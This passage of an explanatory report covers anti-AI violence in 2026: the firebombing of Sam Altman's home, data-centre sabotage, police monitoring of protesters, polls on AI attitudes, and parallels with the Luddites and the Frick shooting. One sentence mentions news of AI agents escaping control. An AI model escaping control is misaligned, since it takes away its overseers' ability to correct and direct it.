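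The recent attacks also look less exceptional beside older cases. According to Lubrano, a Latin American eco-extremist network claimed 48 attacks after it emerged in 2011, including the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico, before its activity subsided. No deaths have been reported in the six attacks counted above. An increase in attacks over AI specifically is still quite likely, because few people outside the industry thought much about AI before late 2022.

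The firebombing and three of the entries in the table fell within eight days in early April. This cluster is the best evidence for a wave, but the known dates suggest that the events had little effect on one another. Moreno-Gama checked into his hotel on the day of the Indianapolis shooting, so he had probably left Texas before it happened. Police chose the date of the arrest in Rome. The attacks in Pisa and near Bourges are the most likely to be connected, since anarchist cells claimed both and they took place at about the same time.

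The firebombing may also have inspired later attacks. Lubrano thought there was a risk of copycats. Some people online approved of what the suspect is accused of, but the Soufan Center found that messages supporting him were far less common than those supporting Luigi Mangione in 2024. None of the later incidents in the table is an attack on an AI executive.

The evidence that attention increased is firmer. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) describes an analysis of posts about data centres, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. The volume of posts surged in April and stayed higher. Each new incident set off far more reposting and commentary than similar events had earlier in the year. Hundreds of posts contained threatening language, but these were a small fraction of the total and came in short bursts. Most direct threats were against buildings rather than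 people.

Anyone following the subject online would therefore have seen talk of attacks rise steeply, whether or not attacks were becoming more common. Threats against local officials may really have increased. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* described the problem as national. But the number of disputes over data centres was growing too. By the end of 2025, hundreds of local groups were opposing data centres in 42 states, so threats could have become more common even if each dispute was no nastier than before.

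### What researchers disagree about

Lubrano sees the firebombing as part of a quiet escalation that has lasted about fifteen years. He thinks more sabotage is likely and that attackers will continue to target both infrastructure and prominent people. Abrams sees a new development, in which AI is turning hostility to technology into a distinct worldview that can lead to violence without another ideology. Veilleux-Lepage calls opposition to AI "a grievance structure" rather than a movement, because the same complaints appeal to the far right, the far left and environmental extremists.

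Others were more cautious. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says that two incidents in April do not establish that a unified movement exists, but that they fit poorly into existing counterterrorism categories. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* reaches a similar conclusion.

Moreno-Gama doesn't fit well in Lubrano's category of anti-technology extremism. Lubrano defines it by its ultimate goal of eradicating technology, but the suspect had told Mills that he didn't oppose AI in general. An anarchist who burns power cables to bring down industrial society has a different aim, even if both attack something connected with AI. Grouping them together may help a company decide where to put its guards, but it explains little about why either of them acted.

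Researchers also disagree about who is most at risk. Clara Broekaert of The Soufan Center told Heatmap that she expected more physical sabotage but not a huge increase in violence against people. Veilleux-Lepage was more worried about local officials. He told Newsweek that as executives hire guards, violence "displaces toward softer, more accessible targets", which he called a substitution effect.

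There is little evidence that attackers target local officials as substitutes for chief executives, although officials are easier to reach because their addresses are often public and they rarely have guards. Somebody shot at Gibson's house after a vote on a local project, four days before the attack on Altman's, and there is no sign that the shooter would have preferred to attack a chief executive. Altman already had guards, and they didn't deter the person who threw the bottle. People angry about a data centre in their town may threaten local officials simply for approving it.

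### Guards, offices and their cost

According to news reports at the time, during the November lockdown, months before the firebombing, OpenAI told employees to stay inside, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with its logo if they left. It is unconfirmed what OpenAI changed after the firebombing or how much it spends on protecting Altman.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges generally have to publish what they spend on a top executive's personal security, because regulators treat it as a benefit. Meta was spending more than $20 million a year on protection for Mark Zuckerberg and his family well before 2026. Nvidia reported about $3.5 million for Jensen Huang in the financial year ending January 2025. Many large companies reviewed their security after the killing of Brian Thompson in December 2024. Most figures for 2026 will appear only in the spring of 2027, and even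 then it will be hard to separate the firebombing's effect on spending from that of Thompson's death.

Lubrano recommended better protection for researchers as well as executives, and power systems that can keep working after losing one cable or substation. Such power systems would have helped in Berlin, and building them doesn't require predicting who will attack next.

### Police bulletins and lawful protest

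American police were already watching opponents of AI before the attack on Altman's home. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a Philadelphia fusion center that shares intelligence between local, state and federal agencies, circulated a confidential bulletin about threats to data centres. Its analysts wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centres, and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, according to *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so the phrase covers much lawful protest.

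The analysts had little evidence of an actual threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they expressed "medium confidence" in a potential danger to data centres in the region but admitted that they had no specific information about plans to attack any. They relied on news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from the Department of Homeland Security. Some of the online posts they cited mentioned burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives, while others were a Facebook meme and references to *Dune*.

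The joke is too common to single anyone out, although Moreno-Gama's username also came from *Dune*, so the analysts could argue that they had noticed something real. He had also asked Stop AI whether he could discuss violence, which was a much better warning sign, but that question reached the group's moderators rather than the police.

The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, produced a similar note in April. Gadget Review's *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics* reports that the note described public opposition to data centres as a possible danger to lawmakers, although the force was not investigating any threat against Congress motivated by data centres. A warning can be reasonable before a specific threat appears, but it should make clear that the danger is hypothetical. Officers could probably do little with this one except pay more attention to protesters.

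WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers. It links the new category of "anti-tech extremism" to National Security Presidential Memo 7, which instructed the Justice Department to target people whose views the administration considers anti-American. According to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, New York City's intelligence and counterterrorism bureau wrote one of the assessments.

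The police and the academics use similar terms but draw different conclusions. Lubrano wants governments to identify violent networks, but warns that treating ordinary critics as a security problem would confirm what extremists already believe about the state. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of public concern rather than extremism. The analysts in Philadelphia blurred that distinction by listing disruptive protest as a sign of extremist risk.

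Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* reported that critics fear the authorities will monitor peaceful opponents and eventually treat them as criminals. Such monitoring has happened in Pennsylvania, where the governor apologised in 2010 after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that concerns about data centres were "legitimate, popular political concerns".

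Industry groups have also linked protest with violence. After the Indianapolis shooting, the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, said that opponents' "increasingly heated and false language" about data centres had consequences. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company was building its own means of monitoring activism. A company has good reason to look for threats against its staff, but tracking activism in general would involve far more people, nearly all of them harmless.

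In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) described officials receiving threats and police arresting residents at public meetings about data centers. Some councils have stopped taking public comments, which may briefly protect officials from abuse but also removes one of the peaceful ways to object.

Police have a practical reason to stay on good terms with protest groups. In November 2025, Stop AI gave the warning about a possible attack on OpenAI, because its members knew Kirchner and had seen him change. Activists who expect to appear in an intelligence report may be slower to give such a warning.

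## Public opposition to AI before and after the attack

Most Americans were uneasy about AI before the attack on Altman's home, and polls since then show much the same attitudes. The main exception is opposition to local data centres, which rose sharply in 2026 but had been rising at about the same pace for a year.

### Opinion in April 2026

Stanford University's annual review of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), came out on 13 April, three days after the attack, and journalists used it to explain the public mood. Most of the surveys in it were from 2024 and 2025. Its main international figures came from an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. 52% agreed that AI products made them nervous, but 59% agreed that the products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier.

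Americans were more pessimistic about AI than most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that 64% were nervous about it and only 31% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February, shortly before the attack. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, while 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. Chatbot use had still grown, from a third of adults in 2024 to about half.

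Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, less than three weeks before the attack. Fifty-five per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that only 26% of voters in a March 2026 NBC News poll had a positive view of AI.

The longest survey series, from Pew Research Center (2026), goes back to 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. On this measure, most of the increase in concern happened as ChatGPT became popular, about three years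 before the attack.

### What changed afterwards

Comparing answers to the same question before and after the attack is the best test of its effect. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers several questions that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked in February and March and again that summer. Quinnipiac repeated one of its March questions for a September release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

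| Opinion | Before the attack | After the attack | Sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Quinnipiac University Poll, both times |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March) | 39% (June–July) | Annenberg Public Policy Center, both times |
| More concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | McClain and Park |
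| AI is moving too fast | 63% (February) | 64% (September) | Gottfried and colleagues, then Labow |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March) | 61% (June–July) | Annenberg Public Policy Center, both times |

The first four differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they go in different directions. The fourth also compares results from two pollsters who asked slightly different questions. Demand for regulation was equally stable. In both Annenberg surveys, about two-thirds of people said the government had done too little.

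Surveys by Gallup and Bentley University don't show that opinion changed in April. Nearly four in ten adults said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reported. But about ten of the twelve months between the surveys came before the attack, and Quinnipiac had already measured an 11-point rise on a similar question by March.

These surveys could still have missed a small effect. The summer Annenberg survey covered 1,320 people and had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so two surveys of that size would have to differ by about five points to be confident of a real change. Other events between March and September, including the warnings from AI researchers that autumn, could also have affected opinion. The attack might have turned a few people against AI and made about as many others more sympathetic to it, leaving the overall results unchanged.

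The 12-point rise in opposition to local data centres is too large to be chance, but there are good reasons to doubt that the attack caused it. It would be strange for a firebombing over fears of human extinction to increase opposition to local data centres without changing people's opinion of AI. Opposition had also been growing quickly for a year. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that 26% of voters opposed local construction in March 2025, 52% in December and 65% in April 2026. That is a rise of about three points a month throughout, the same rate as in the two Annenberg surveys.

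Nearly all the growth between those surveys was in strong opposition. The share of adults who strongly opposed a new data centre nearby rose from 31% in the spring to 44% by the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

### No known poll on the attack

No pollster is known to have asked Americans about the firebombing, or whether violence against AI companies is ever justified. Most claims about public sympathy for the suspect therefore rest on social media. The Week's *AI* quoted a Reddit user who predicted that violence would become "much more common", and reported that some activists called Moreno-Gama a hero. In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026), the news agency AFP described TikTok commentators who played down or justified the attacks. People who approve of an attack have more reason to post about it than people who disapprove, so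 such comments can't show how common approval is.

The nearest comparison is an RMG Research poll about the vandalism of Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025 by people protesting against Elon Musk. The pollsters described violence and property attacks as "always difficult to see", then asked whether the attacks on Tesla were justified. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported that 19% said yes, 70% said no and 11% were unsure. Support for firebombing an occupied home would probably be lower, because most people care more about lives than about cars. Westwood's work on badly worded questions is another reason to think 19% is too high.

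YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) measured attitudes toward political violence, not AI. Of the 1,115 adult citizens surveyed from 27 to 30 April, 5% said it was sometimes justified for politicians to call for violence against their political enemies. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. It is unclear how many of them would tolerate violence against the head of an AI company.

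### Why people oppose AI

Within a week of the attack, Fortune (2026) attributed the backlash against AI to fears about jobs, electricity bills and danger to children. Polls show that people have all three fears, but other worries are at least as widespread.

| Concern | Share of US adults | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders of AI companies | 74% have little or no trust in them | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
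| Human survival | 73% are concerned, including 38% who are very concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Jobs | 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years | McClain and Park, June |
| Privacy | 71% expect their personal information to be less secure | Gottfried and colleagues, February |
| Electricity costs | about 47% oppose a local data centre partly for this reason | Quinnipiac University Poll, March |
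| Water use | about 42% oppose a local data centre partly for this reason | Quinnipiac University Poll, March |

The last two figures combine two answers. In March, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason and 64% cited water use.

The table doesn't show which worry matters most, because its questions aren't equally easy to agree with. Being "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat takes less conviction than predicting that jobs will disappear. Annenberg made a fairer comparison by asking about 13 areas of life in the same way and subtracting the share who expected a negative effect from the share who expected a positive one. Privacy scored lowest, at -63 points, followed by children's safety online (-50), jobs (-46) and the accuracy of online news (-39). Only medical research had a positive score. The published results don't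 include a score for extinction.

Many people expect AI to harm other workers more than themselves. In March, 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. This may be another reason why none of the known attacks was clearly motivated by job loss.

The suspect's stated fear was more common than much of the April coverage implied. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that Americans were pessimistic mainly because of more immediate concerns, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. By September, nearly three-quarters of the public was at least somewhat concerned about human survival, according to a Quinnipiac poll. This doesn't mean that most Americans expected extinction, because the poll followed weeks of news about AI agents escaping control, and people can be concerned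 about something they think unlikely. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

His support for regulation in January was also ordinary. In March, 74% of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Someone who feared extinction in 2026 therefore had many potential allies, including people who cared mostly about privacy or jobs, but the document's alleged call for killing set him apart from them.

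His age group was becoming more hostile to AI too. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, the first time a majority had given that answer. Young adults were also the most opposed to local data centres, at 70%.

### Data centres and the ballot

Local campaigns against data centres often succeeded before the attack. Data Center Watch, a research project tracking these disputes, estimated that $64 billion of American projects were blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the next three months. Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The dollar totals probably overstate what opponents achieved, because delayed projects may still go ahead and developers sometimes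 drop plans for lack of power or money. A comparable total for 2026 is unconfirmed.

Polls differ on how many people oppose nearby data centres mostly because they offer different answer options. Quinnipiac found 65% opposed in March, while Annenberg found 49% at about the same time. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and many did. Among people who took a side, about 73% were opposed in Quinnipiac's survey and 70% in Annenberg's. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar result, with seven in ten opposed.

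Protesters rallied in dozens of states that summer. Police arrested almost 40 people in connection with protests against data centres between 1 January and 10 August 2026 (Martindale, 2026, *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers*), a small number for a movement active across the country.

State governments also responded. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres, Annenberg reported. Pennsylvania's lawmakers and its governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed on new rules for data centres as part of the state's 2026–27 budget. In a Quinnipiac poll taken in June, before the agreement, 24% of the state's voters approved of how Shapiro was handling the issue, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

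Much of this opposition may be open to negotiation. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for statewide bans on new data centers softened if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. Similar promises would not satisfy someone who believes the data centers will contribute to human extinction.

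Voters had started to punish politicians over data centres before the attack. In November 2025, Georgia's voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were an issue. In the week of the firebombing, voters in a town of 12,000 near St Louis removed every incumbent on the ballot after the council approved a data centre.

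Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Labow reported that in late September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) also found that people wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but trusted neither party to do it. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

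Public opinion of AI was still negative in the last weeks of the campaign. ABC News published *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) on 21 October. Nine days later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But a voter can hold that opinion and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, and how much AI affected the results is unconfirmed.

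No evidence shows that the attack changed any of these policies. The new state measures deal with data centres, which were already unpopular for reasons unrelated to the suspect's document. Lawmakers would have had little reason to respond to an attack motivated by fear of extinction with rules about electricity. The attack may have made some politicians more cautious about meeting campaigners, or more willing to hear them, but nobody has published evidence of either.

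### The Luddites and the shooting of Henry Clay Frick

After the attack, several commentators looked for historical parallels. Lubrano mentioned the Luddites, whose name people now use for anyone who dislikes new technology. The original movement began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 among workers who made stockings on hand-powered knitting frames, which had existed for more than 200 years. The knitters objected to employers who cut pay, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make shoddy stockings that undercut the trade. They smashed those employers' frames at night and often left others alone.

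The movement spread north in 1812. In Yorkshire, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand attacked the shearing machines that were replacing them, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills with steam-powered looms. Most of these workers couldn't vote, and trade unions were illegal. The knitters asked Parliament to regulate their trade. A bill passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it.

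The government responded mainly with force. It sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and Parliament made breaking a knitting frame punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering the mill owner William Horsfall. Machine-breaking declined after that, although some Nottinghamshire employers had also raised pay.

The people fighting data centres resemble the Luddites in that they have local support and want things a company or council could grant. But they can vote, sue and organise openly, and they have stopped many projects without breaking anything. Moreno-Gama resembles the Luddites much less. He wasn't defending a trade, he is accused of attacking a person's home rather than a machine, and no community is known to have sheltered him. The closest Luddite parallel is Horsfall's murder, but his killers belonged to a group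 of workers whose livelihoods his machines threatened.

Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the threats reminded him of the Second Industrial Revolution, from the late 1800s to the early 1900s, when technology changed quickly and institutions lagged behind. He thought the attacker was most likely just a disturbed individual, but that Altman had come to represent a change that made many people anxious.

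Tomic's period also includes a closer parallel to the attack. In July 1892, during a strike at the Homestead steelworks in Pennsylvania, a young anarchist named Alexander Berkman shot and stabbed the company's chairman, Henry Clay Frick, in his office. Berkman, who didn't work there, hoped his example would rouse the workers. Frick survived, the strikers disowned the attack, and Berkman spent 14 years in prison. The strike collapsed that November. Many historians think the shooting reduced public sympathy for the strikers, but the state militia had already taken over the town, so the strikers might have lost anyway.
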